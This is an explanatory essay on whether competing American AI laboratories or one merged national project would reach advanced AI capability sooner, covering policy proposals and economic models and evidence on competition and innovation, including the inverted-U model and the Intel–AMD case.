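# Rival AI laboratories or one national project: which moves faster?

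## What is being compared: rival laboratories and one national project

A handful of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence in the United States, competing for customers, researchers and chips. Since 2024, officials, executives and commentators have raised the idea of replacing that arrangement with one national project. Such a change would affect who controls the technology, who profits from it and how carefully people build it. It would also affect speed, meaning how soon the country reaches a given level of AI capability. People who favor a single project disagree about speed, since some expect the project to win a race and others hope it would make racing less intense.

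Economists have long studied whether competition speeds up research in ordinary industries, but they have found no general rule. In one influential model, research first rises and then falls as competition intensifies.

### The American laboratories at the end of 2026

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train their own large models.

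AI laboratories all depend on computing power, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A laboratory uses computing power to train new models, to run the smaller experiments it uses to decide what to train, and to serve customers. A chip serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time, so every laboratory has to decide on its research share, the fraction of its computing power that goes to improving capability.

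The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in a *Guardian* article, summarised in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), that a company spends enormous sums on a model that a newer one may displace within months. Chinese developers add to the pressure, as their open models may trail the American leaders by only a few months. As models grow more alike, it also gets harder to charge a high price for any of them.

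This commercial pressure is also why people worry about the rivalry. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa describe a company that recognises the danger of moving too quickly but concludes that it cannot slow down because a competitor will not. The heads of the companies have begun to say similar things. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft spoke in favour of regulation or shared limits on 30 November 2026. These measures would bind the companies without merging them.

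### What a merger could look like

A merged project is a single organisation with the computing power and staff that several domestic laboratories would otherwise have. The state or a company could run it.

In a state-run project, a government agency would employ the researchers, control the data centres and set the research agenda. Profit would no longer be a motive, but ambition would remain, as would the fear that a foreign laboratory or project could reach the goal first.

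A state-backed private monopoly would keep its shareholders and customers. The government might create one by merging the existing companies or by closing every laboratory except the leader, and the two methods would affect speed differently. A merger moves staff and chips into the surviving organisation, whereas after a closure the survivor still has to hire the staff and acquire the chips. If it doesn't, the country loses some of its research effort without pooling any of it.

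There are halfway forms as well. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mention a central project that would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and broadest stage of building a model. It would then share its models with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Rivalry would survive in products and disappear from the stage where most of the raw capability comes from. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system that matches or exceeds people at more or less any mental task.)

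Public ownership is a separate matter, though the word "nationalisation" covers it too. A government can own part of every laboratory and leave them competing with each other. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sets out a range of such schemes, from small non-voting stakes to a fund that pays citizens a dividend, and reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Kalash wants an independent fund to hold any such stake, with its voting rights capped or suspended. Voting rights matter for speed because an owner with large voting stakes in every laboratory gains little when one beats another, and could tell them all to slow down. A passive owner of 5 percent could not do this, so the laboratories would compete much as before.

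Laboratories that work on a common government programme have not merged either. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission commits over $5 billion to using AI in research across 278 projects. In October 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. These companies are helping scientists use AI while still competing with one another to build it.

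### Who wants a single project, and who does not

The most official of the proposals is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. Its twelve members approved the report unanimously.

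The commission's recommendation is less radical than its name suggests. The commission recommended multiyear contracts for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", in the plural, and a "DX Rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Congress could do both and leave every laboratory independent, so citing the commission in favour of a merger overstates what it recommended.

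Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is also of limited use for judging speed, because no private companies were competing to build a bomb in 1942. The government created an effort on a scale that had not existed before. The project therefore shows how fast a government can move when it starts something, but very little about what happens when it merges rivals that are already at work.

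Futurism reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, one of the rival laboratories, had said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes him spending that weekend answering questions on X about a contract he had signed with the Pentagon, hours after it had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". People were discussing a state takeover of AI companies at the time, and Altman was speaking without preparation and offered no plan.

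Later proposals would take the companies away from their owners. In August Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable. On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Three days later his *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) said the owners should get no compensation and proposed seizing the companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. His argument is about sovereignty and danger. Seizing the companies would give them one owner, but combining them into one project would take a further decision.

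Adam Thierer opposes all this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects both to "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, markets are a discovery process in which firms try different ideas and the results show which ones work. Under government ownership, he argues, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to build. This argument concerns speed as well as liberty, and it is strongest where nobody yet knows the right approach. It is much weaker against a passive 5 percent stake, which leaves firms to run their own experiments. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, takes a milder version of the same position, preferring the state to act as a referee rather than the main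 player.

The federal government had not settled on its role by the end of 2026. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due within 120 days on the government's role in overseeing AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, told reporters that "the risk of not being first is high" (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Congress was focused on rules for an industry of separate firms. After Democrats won both houses in November, attention there turned to oversight hearings, chip exports and the reporting of safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

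### Speed as a date

Speed here means how early in calendar time anyone in the country reaches a stated level of capability.

"Anyone" means that the country's date is the date of its fastest laboratory. If three rivals would arrive at times T₁, T₂ and T₃, the country arrives at the earliest of the three, min(T₁, T₂, T₃). For example, if they would arrive in March 2029, January 2030 and June 2031, a merged project has to beat March 2029, not just the average of the three dates. Nobody knows the dates beforehand, so the comparison is between expected dates, and having several attempts gives some protection against any one of them going badly.

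A laboratory or project "reaches" a capability when the capability exists, whether or not the public can use it. Public release can come much later. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. A merged project with no competitor might hold a finished model back for even longer, but the delay would not change the date on which it reached the capability.

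A safety delay counts toward the time measured if it comes before the capability exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Such a rule would push back the date under either arrangement. Measuring the date does not imply that an early one is good, and it may be bad.

Research on competition and innovation usually measures patents or research budgets, which are imperfect proxies for when a technology arrives. A patent requires the inventor to publish the method, so a company may prefer to keep a valuable training technique secret. Companies also file patents to block competitors, so a merged firm with nobody to block could file fewer while moving just as fast. Research budgets measure spending rather than results. If three laboratories each pay for the same failed experiment, spending triples but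 the technology arrives no sooner. When rivals bid up the salaries of the same few hundred researchers, recorded spending rises but the amount of research may not. A study that finds competition raises research spending is therefore evidence about effort, and showing that the technology would arrive earlier requires a further argument.

### Hadshar and Davidson on the net effect

Hadshar and Davidson address speed under a merger most directly, but only in a few lines of a note they present as rough work. One factor they weigh is computing power. Combining the chips of all the western laboratories would give one project far more than any of them has now, and they expect this by itself to speed up development.

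They also list things that could slow the project down. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might respond by trying to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They decline to say whether these outweigh the things that could speed the project up.

That verdict seems right given the evidence in the note, which puts no number on any of these effects. The gain from pooling looks the most solid, because the chips can be counted, but it depends on the assumption that a laboratory with three times the computing power arrives much sooner. How much sooner would have to be calculated. Bureaucracy and lost innovation are plausible effects, but the note gives no case in which either delayed a comparable project.

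They are mainly interested in the lead over China rather than the American date. If a merger brought the American date forward by a year and the Chinese date forward by two, the country would be faster but its lead would be smaller. They also note that a larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause later, so a merged project could be able to move faster but choose not to. They doubt that it would, because a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. Their tentative conclusion against centralising rests on the danger of concentrated power, not on speed.

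They remark in passing that teams inside one project might still race each other, so a merger would not necessarily end all rivalry. They also remark that rising costs push towards fewer laboratories, but not necessarily towards only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. A single project would avoid paying for training twice, but competition might increase innovation enough to cover the extra cost.

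### Spillovers and automated research

How much a merger adds depends partly on how much the laboratories already learn from each other. A spillover is the part of one laboratory's findings that its rivals can use. Spillovers happen when researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk, or when a competitor studies a released product for clues to how it was built. In a merged project everyone could in principle see everything, but if spillovers are already large, the country has much of that benefit without a merger. A merger would save more duplicated work if spillovers are small, because several laboratories may then be solving the same problem in secret.

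Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers and engineers did, including writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Policymakers in Washington are already considering it. Lau and colleagues describe a draft bill with disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Human researchers need chips for their experiments. With automated research, the chips also run the researchers, so a project that doubles its computing power can roughly double its research staff almost immediately. That strengthens the case for pooling computing power. Automation also weakens some arguments about motivation, since an AI system does not work harder because a competitor has released a product, although people would still decide how many chips to give it.

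### Four quantities

Whether rival laboratories or one national project would move faster depends on the resources each project has, the share of them that goes into research, the variety of approaches and how well the effort is run.

The comparison depends on both resources and the share of them that goes to research. Suppose three equal laboratories each have 100 units of computing power and put 60 percent into research, for a national total of 180 units. If they merge and the new organisation, with no domestic competitor to fear, lets its research share fall to 40 percent, it puts 120 of its 300 units into research. The country's total falls by a third, while its largest single effort doubles. If the share fell to 20 percent, the largest effort would be back at 60 units, and the merger would have gained nothing on either measure. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting chips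 is not enough. The share could also rise, since a state-run project with no customers to serve might put far more than 60 percent into research.

Whether the total effort or the largest single effort matters more depends on whether progress requires a variety of approaches. If the way forward is well understood and mostly a question of scale, one big effort should get there first. If it is not, several laboratories with different ideas have a better chance that one of them is right, as in Thierer's discovery process. But rivals copy each other, so three laboratories may be trying fewer than three approaches. A merged project could also fund competing approaches, but its managers would have to keep paying for the ones they did not believe in.

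Management quality is the hardest of the four to predict. Two teams with identical chips can progress at very different rates, depending on whom they hire, which experiments they stop and how quickly they make decisions. If one of several rival laboratories is badly run, the country's date hardly changes, because the fastest laboratory sets it, whereas a badly run merged project delays the whole country.

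## Why more competition can raise or lower research: the inverted-U model

A company has a reason to do research when it would earn more with the result than without it. Rivals can weaken that reason by taking away profit from the new product, or strengthen it by taking away profit from the current one. For decades economists had separate theories for these two effects, which gave opposite answers about whether competition increases research.

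### The older dispute

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may still progress more slowly than one that never does. He compared investing while technology changes quickly to shooting at a moving target. Companies therefore need some protection for what they hope to earn, such as a patent, a period of secrecy or long contracts signed in advance.

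Suppose every factory in an industry makes a product for $60 and sells it for $60, and customers buy 40 units a day. One factory discovers a process that cuts its cost to $40. It can charge just under $60, take all the customers and earn about $800 a day. If the research cost $200,000, the factory needs 250 days without imitators to recover it. If rivals copy the process after 100 days and drive the price down to $40, the factory loses $120,000, so an owner who expects this will not do the research.

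Schumpeter wrote that the threat of a new technology "disciplines before it attacks", even when a company is alone in its field. His example, which Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter* recounts, was the Aluminum Company of America. By 1929 the real price of its product had fallen to 8.8 percent of the 1890 level, while its output had grown from 30 metric tons to 103,400. So a monopolist can keep improving for decades. We can't tell from this example whether several aluminium companies would have improved faster, because it offers no comparison.

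Kenneth Arrow came to the opposite conclusion in 1962 by asking what a monopolist gives up when it innovates. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the theory, sets out the argument. If customers in the factory example buy 40 units a day at $60 and one fewer for every extra dollar on the price, a monopolist with a cost of $60 per unit does best by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400 a day. With the new process it would charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900, so it gains $500 a day from the invention. The same invention raises the daily profit of a factory in the competitive industry from zero to $800. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect.

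Arrow's monopolist was completely secure, because nobody else could invent anything. In 1982 Richard Gilbert (who later wrote the survey) and David Newbery let an outsider bid for the patent too. If the outsider wins, competition with the old monopolist keeps its price just under $60, so it earns $800 a day and the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it remains the only seller and can charge $70, so it earns $900 a day. The monopolist will therefore pay up to $900 a day for the patent, while the outsider will pay at most $800. The same invention was worth only $500 a day to the secure monopolist, which would still have earned $400 without it.

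This result depends on the assumption that whoever spends most is certain to get the patent, which is rarely true of research. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that when success is uncertain, the incumbent will patent the innovation less than half the time. Her argument is strongest for large advances. If the new process cut the cost to $10, its owner would charge $55 and the old process would be worthless, so the monopolist and the outsider would each earn $2,025 a day from winning. But the monopolist earns $400 a day until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. For small improvements, Gilbert notes, one can still construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as an entrant.

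Salant (1982) made a different objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If the winner can sell the patent, an outsider that is better at research can win it and sell it to the monopolist, who values it more. The more efficient researcher then does the work, although the monopoly may well survive.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

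Arrow's argument and the bidding contest both depend on the inventor being able to stop everyone else from using the invention. AI laboratories rely heavily on secrecy, which does not stop a rival from finding the same technique independently. Gilbert describes a model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz for such cases, in which competition can reduce progress. If four factories share the market and each sells ten units a day, a saving of $20 a unit is worth only $200 a day to each of them. Each has less reason to pay for the research than a single large factory would, and those that do pay duplicate each other's work. In that model, more competitors can mean more total spending on research but a smaller improvement.

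Arrow also compared ways of making the same product more cheaply, whereas a new AI model is often a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking of competition above monopoly can then reverse, because a monopolist can sell both the old and new products and charge different customers different prices. A laboratory would do this if it kept selling an older model as a budget option. But if the new product makes the old one obsolete, Gilbert finds that the competitive firm again has the stronger incentive. The direction of the replacement effect in AI therefore depends on how much customers will still pay for the older model.

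### Two firms, level or one step apart

These older theories mostly compare a monopoly with an outsider or with many identical firms. But there are only a few frontier laboratories, and they already have products and can overtake one another. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model of this kind of rivalry and used it to explain a pattern in British patent data.

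The model describes an industry with two firms. Sometimes the firms are neck-and-neck, meaning their technology is equal and one advance would put either ahead. At other times one firm leads by one step. The gap never grows, because whenever the leader advances again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing from another advance, so it does no research.

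The leader earns a profit of π and the laggard earns nothing. When two firms are level, their profits depend on product-market competition, which is how far rivals with equally good products drive down each other's profits. Aghion and colleagues measure it with a number Δ between 1/2 and 1, and each level firm earns (1 − Δ)π. At Δ = 1/2, the two firms collude fully and split π equally. At Δ = 1, they undercut each other until neither earns anything. Getting ahead raises a level firm's profit from (1 − Δ)π to π, a gain of Δπ. Stronger competition increases this gain because it lowers the profits of level firms but not the leader's.

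Each firm chooses an arrival rate n, the chance per unit of time that its research succeeds. A rate of 2 a year means an expected wait of half a year. The rate costs n²/2, so doubling it quadruples the cost. A laggard can also copy the leader at no cost, which adds h to its arrival rate.

To see how much research the firms choose, write V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ for the value of being ahead, level and behind. Raising n a little costs n per extra unit, which is the slope of n²/2, and buys a better chance of moving up one step. A firm should keep raising n until it equals the value of that step:

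n₀ = V₁ − V₀ for a level firm

n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁ for a laggard

Aghion and colleagues solve the case in which firms do not discount the future. Only average income over the long run then matters, and it is the same whether a firm starts ahead, level or behind. So the following three expressions, which add the expected gains and losses from changing position to current income, must be equal:

Ahead: π − (n₋₁ + h)n₀

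Level: (1 − Δ)π + n₀² − n₀n₋₁ − n₀²/2

Behind: (n₋₁ + h)n₋₁ − n₋₁²/2

The leader earns π but may lose its lead. A level firm earns its part of the shared market, may get ahead, may fall behind, and pays for its research. The laggard has only its chance of catching up, less what it spends. Setting the first expression equal to the second leaves n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ, and solving this gives the research of each level firm:

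n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

Setting the second equal to the third gives the research of the laggard:

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

As Δ goes up, n₀ goes up. This is the escape-competition effect, the extra research that level rivals do because getting ahead frees them from low profits. Meanwhile n₋₁ goes down. A laggard that succeeds only draws level, and strong competition has made that a poor position to reach. The research it gives up for this reason is the discouragement effect. (Aghion and colleagues call it the Schumpeterian effect.)

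Total innovation follows from how long the industry spends in each condition. Two level firms between them produce an advance at a rate of 2n₀, so they stay level for 1/(2n₀) on average. The gap then lasts for 1/(n₋₁ + h) on average, until the laggard closes it. Each full round contains two advances, one that opens the gap and one that closes it. Dividing two by the average length of a round gives the total:

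4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

### A worked case

Let π = 1 and h = 0.5. The formulas then give these values:

| Competition Δ | Research by each level firm | Research by the laggard | Share of time with a leader and a laggard | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 55% | 1.108 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 65% | 1.154 |
| 1 (no collusion) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 71% | 1.146 |

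Total innovation rises by 4 percent to a peak of about 1.155, when Δ is roughly 0.81, and then falls by less than 1 percent. Individual firms react much more strongly. As collusion falls from full to none, a level firm raises its research by 62 percent and a laggard cuts its research by 40 percent.

Total innovation changes so little because of what Aghion and colleagues call the composition effect. More competition makes level firms break away sooner and laggards catch up more slowly, so the industry spends more of its time with a leader and a laggard. During that time the leader does no research and the laggard has little to gain from it. If Δ rose from 0.5 to 1 but the industry still spent only 55 percent of its time in that state, total innovation would reach 1.34 instead of 1.146. Across a whole economy, the same percentages give the share of industries with a leader and a laggard at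 any one time.

Under this measure, a laggard's catching up counts as innovation, even by free copying, although it gives the laggard only a capability that the leader already has. In the model only level firms move the frontier, so catching up affects when new capabilities arrive only because the laggard must draw level before the next frontier step can come. Advances that open a gap alternate with advances that close one, so level firms make exactly half of all advances. If the unit of time is a year, ten frontier steps take an average of 18.0 years at Δ = 0.5 (full collusion), 17.3 years at 0.75 and 17.5 years at 1. Going from full collusion to the best possible level of competition saves less than nine months.

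Strictly, π = 1 is a limiting case, because it requires a leader with no costs. A more realistic step, which makes each worker a third more productive, gives π = 0.25. If h is also 0.25, every rate in the table halves, but the percentages stay the same.

Changing the speed of copying, h, does alter the shape of the curve on its own. With the profit from leading, π, set at 1, research rises and then falls only if h is between about 0.19 and 0.66. At every level of competition, more competition lowers total innovation if copying is slower than that and raises it if copying is faster, because laggards then soon draw level and level firms want to escape. Laboratories that trail each other by only a few months may be near the fast end, but the threshold rises with the profit from leading, which could be very large in AI. Without figures for the speed of copying and that profit, we cannot use the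 model to tell which side of the peak the laboratories are on.

### How much depends on the single step

The curve depends most on the assumption that the leader does no research. This fits AI badly, because a laboratory that takes the lead normally starts training its next model right away. Aghion and colleagues adopted the assumption partly for convenience. Two of them, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, had already studied a version with other economists that put no limit on the gap between leader and follower, and its equations can't be solved by hand.

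*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews what economists found when they later changed the model's assumptions. (Rachel Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper.) Aamir Hashmi allowed wider technology gaps between firms and found that competition could raise innovation, lower it or do first one and then the other, depending on how close the firms' technologies were. Pilar Beneito and colleagues added the risk that a laggard goes out of business. That risk gives laggards a reason to innovate even when catching up would bring little profit, which offsets the discouragement effect. In their version, competition either raises innovation throughout or produces the inverted U.

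These variations keep the two incentives but change their combined effect. It is reasonable to expect laboratories that are level with each other to work harder when being level is unprofitable, and those far behind to become discouraged. The claim that some middle degree of competition is best for AI is much weaker, because it depends on how fast laggards catch up and what leaders do with a lead. Automated research could change both.

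### Why a merger to one is not on the curve

Every point on the curve describes two firms, and Δ measures how intensely they compete, so the left end is not a monopoly and a national merger would not be a move towards it. At Δ = 1/2 the firms collude perfectly whenever they are level, yet each still does research at a rate of 0.62, because the one that gets ahead can stop sharing and take the whole of π. In general, fully colluding firms choose a rate of √(h² + π) − h, which is above zero whenever there is any profit to be made.

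If both firms had a single owner but earned the same profits as before, the owner's total income would be π whether the firms were level or one was ahead. Level firms would earn π/2 each, while a leader would earn π and the other firm nothing. Research would add costs without raising income, so the owner would do none. Total innovation would be zero, compared with 1.11 under full collusion.

That zero arises because profits in the model depend only on the gap between the firms, and customers receive the rest of the benefit through lower prices, so it isn't a forecast for a merged project. A real monopolist keeps part of the benefit of a better product, which is why the secure factory in Arrow's comparison still gained $500 a day. The calculation does show that removing the last rival is different from softening the competition between two. No point on the curve represents that removal, so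 neither the 4 percent rise nor the shallow fall indicates how large its effect would be.

The curve is more useful for mergers that leave some competition. Griffith and Van Reenen cite an argument by Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, that the most contested mergers happen in markets where competition is already weak. Those markets are on the rising side of the curve, so a further loss of competition should reduce innovation. This reasoning could apply to a merger that reduced the number of American laboratories from five to four, but only roughly, because a merger changes the number of firms as well as how hard they compete.

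The model also leaves out the main technical reason for merging, which is that a large pool of chips could make research more productive. It assumes that research at rate n costs n²/2, so two firms that each choose a rate of 1 pay 1 between them, while a single firm would pay 2 for a rate of 2. If pooling chips does raise productivity, this cost assumption biases the model against a merged project.

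A merged project may still face a foreign rival, a laboratory or project in another country that could reach the goal first. One could then treat the merged project and this rival as the two firms in the model. But total innovation would include the foreign firm's advances, and the question here is when someone in this country reaches the goal.

The factory example fits this situation better. A merged company that could lose its customers to a foreign laboratory is like the threatened monopolist, and has more to gain from an advance than a secure one would. Its incentive would be less than the full $900 because, unlike a patent, being first in AI does not stop a foreign laboratory from making the same advance later. If the government also kept foreign models out of the home market, much of the threat would disappear, and the company's incentive would be closer to the $500 of Arrow's secure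 monopolist.

None of this applies to a state-run project that sells nothing, because it has no profits for a new model to displace and no prospect of earning any. How much research it does depends on its budget and on what the officials in charge want.

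## What studies of real industries have found

To test whether competition speeds up innovation, economists have to measure both and rule out the possibility that innovation caused the change in competition. Much of the disagreement among the studies comes from how they handle these problems.

### The British patents behind the inverted U

Aghion and colleagues followed 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each company's American patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They then averaged these figures by industry and year, which gave 354 observations.

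The study measured competition by profit margins. For each company, it subtracted the cost of capital from operating profit and divided the result by sales. It then averaged these margins across the industry and subtracted the average from 1. An industry with an average margin of 10 percent therefore scores 0.90, and one where prices only just cover costs scores 1. The study used margins rather than market shares because many British companies sold abroad, so their share of the British market was a poor guide to the competition they faced.

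Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95 and then fell. The median industry also scored about 0.95, so the sample had many industries on both sides of the peak. The published coefficients imply that an industry with a 10 percent margin produces 36 percent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 2 percent margin produces 20 percent fewer. The model can produce a curve of the right shape, but in its worked example total innovation varied by only about 4 percent, far less than these estimates.

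A successful invention may raise a company's margins, which would make weak competition look like the cause of the invention. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in British and European policy that had little obvious connection with how inventive an industry was. These were the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, such as steel in 1987; the European single market; and cases in which the Monopolies and Mergers Commission made an industry change its structure or conduct, such as brewing in 1986. Using these changes to isolate the effect of competition barely changed the curve.

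The evidence was weaker for research spending than for patents. The relationship was again an inverted U, but it was not statistically significant, partly because few British companies had to report their research spending before 1990.

They also tested whether it matters how evenly matched the rivals are. For each company they calculated how far its productivity fell short of the best in its industry. As the model predicts, the gaps were wider in more competitive industries. Industries with below-median gaps, where rivals were most evenly matched, patented more at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper. Competition therefore seems to matter most among companies with similar technology, though it can still either increase or reduce their research.

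The statistician Andrew Gelman revisited these data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He reports that the inverted U held up but is sensitive to the assumption that all industries share one curve. Anyone who applies the British curve to AI also assumes that AI laboratories respond to competition as brewers and steelmakers did. In an earlier version of the report, he also raised major concerns about using patents to measure innovation.

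Even if the curve did apply, it would be hard to place the laboratories on it. A company that spends more on chips and research than it earns has a negative margin, so it scores above 1 on the index. That score would indicate extreme competition, although the company might be investing heavily because it expects large profits later.

### Other countries, other slopes

In *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), Aamir Hashmi ran a similar test on listed American manufacturers. He too used citation-weighted patents and measured competition by how little companies charged above their costs. To isolate the effect of competition, he used exchange rates, which make foreign goods cheaper or more expensive for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's inventions. He found that more competition went with somewhat less innovation.

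Hashmi could reconcile this with the British result by assuming that rivals were less evenly matched in American industries than in British ones, and he found support for that in the data. A firm that is far behind gives up more easily, so the discouragement effect matters more. But he also accepted that the results might differ simply because the two studies used different data and samples.

Another American study makes his explanation harder to accept. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, used more than two decades of data on manufacturing industries and found more innovation in more competitive markets, measured by both patents and productivity growth. The result held when they allowed for a curved relationship in different ways and when they changed their measure of market power. Both studies cover American manufacturing, so how evenly matched American rivals are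 can't by itself explain why one found that competition had a negative effect and the other a positive one. At least part of the difference must come from the samples or the methods.

Patent law may also be part of the problem. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a paper in which Correa re-examined the British result and found a break in 1982, when the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Competition and innovation rose together before the break, but he found no relationship afterwards. Since the British study counted American patents, a change in how American courts treated them could look like a change in how much companies invented.

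Elsewhere the results are just as mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen list support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and evidence against it from Sweden and Japan. In Spain, more competition went with more innovation at every level of competition. They judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", although the average relationship is more positive than negative. They are not neutral, since both co-wrote some of the studies they review.

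That judgement seems to overstate the support for the full curve a little. Evidence from many countries supports the rising half, but the falling half appears in only some of the data, and nobody has shown that the peak would be in the same place in a different industry.

Earlier work by the two of them with Richard Blundell went beyond patents and used a list of more than 4,000 technologically important and commercially successful British innovations, which experts had identified. Industries that opened up to imports or became less concentrated went on to produce more innovations. But within an industry, companies with large market shares innovated more than small ones and gained more stock market value from an innovation. A dominant company can therefore be the most inventive one in a competitive industry. These companies still had rivals, though, so we can't infer that they would have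 done as well alone.

### Level and lagging rivals in an experiment

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) ran a laboratory experiment for *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* because nobody can assign real companies to be technologically level with their rivals or behind them. Participants acted as companies and paid for a chance to move their technology up one step. The experimenters increased competition by reducing how much two level players earned. Level players then invested more in getting ahead, while players who had fallen behind invested less, especially when the game was short.

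This is the cleanest support for the two incentives in the model, since only the payoffs changed. The results show that people respond to such incentives roughly as the model assumes. But because the experimenters took the payoffs and the one-step ladder from the theory, the results can't show that companies in any particular industry face those incentives.

### Chinese imports in Europe and America

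When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, Western manufacturers suddenly faced more competition. Griffith and Van Reenen compare two studies of how companies reacted.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied companies in 12 European countries from the mid-1990s. They measured competition by the growth of Chinese imports in a company's industry, and innovation by patents, with and without weighting for citations. Companies more exposed to Chinese imports cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. The result held when the researchers looked only at competition from the abolition of import quotas on textiles and clothing.

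David Autor and co-authors (2020) asked the same question about American companies and found that those more exposed to Chinese imports took out fewer patents. To separate China's rise from events inside the United States, they used the growth of Chinese imports in the same industries in Europe. Bloom and other colleagues then applied that method to the European data and still found a positive effect, so the method does not seem to explain the difference in results.

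Both teams suggest that the inverted U could explain why Chinese competition affected innovation differently in Europe and America. European markets were more regulated and fragmented than American ones in the 1990s, so Chinese competition may have moved European companies up the rising side of the curve and American companies further down the falling side. This is plausible, but both teams proposed it after seeing the results. It also requires American manufacturing to be on the falling side, which is consistent with Hashmi's results but not with Correa and Ornaghi's.

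Bloom and his colleagues have another explanation for the European result. When a company loses a product line to cheaper imports, it still has the skilled workers from that line, and it gives up little by putting them to work on new products. Similarly, if an AI laboratory lost customers to a rival, it could use the chips that had served them for research, at least until the lost revenue forced it to cut back.

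These studies come closest to the case of a merged project with a foreign rival, but the similarity is limited. Cheap imports mainly take away sales, whereas a foreign AI laboratory could also reach the next capability first.

### Intel with and without AMD

Studies of a single industry can directly examine what would happen with fewer rivals. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied personal computer processors, 95 percent of which were sold by Intel and its smaller rival AMD. Their data cover every quarter from 1993 to 2004. They could measure how much better each new chip was directly from standard speed tests, so they did not need patents.

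No one has observed Intel without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon simulated it. They built a model in which the two companies set prices and research budgets and customers decide when to upgrade. They chose values for customers' preferences and each company's research productivity so that the model reproduced the prices, market shares and rate of improvement in the data. Then they removed AMD and solved the model again.

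Intel alone was 4.2 percent faster. In the table, a step is a quality improvement of about 20 percent, and the last column is calculated from the rate.

| Who makes the chips | Research spending per quarter | Steps per quarter | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 | 16.7 quarters |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 | 16.0 quarters |
| A planner serving the public | $6,672 million | 0.869 | 11.5 quarters |

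Removing AMD shortens four years of progress by about two months, but doubles research spending. A study that measured innovation by research budgets would therefore have reported a very large gain, even though progress was only slightly faster.

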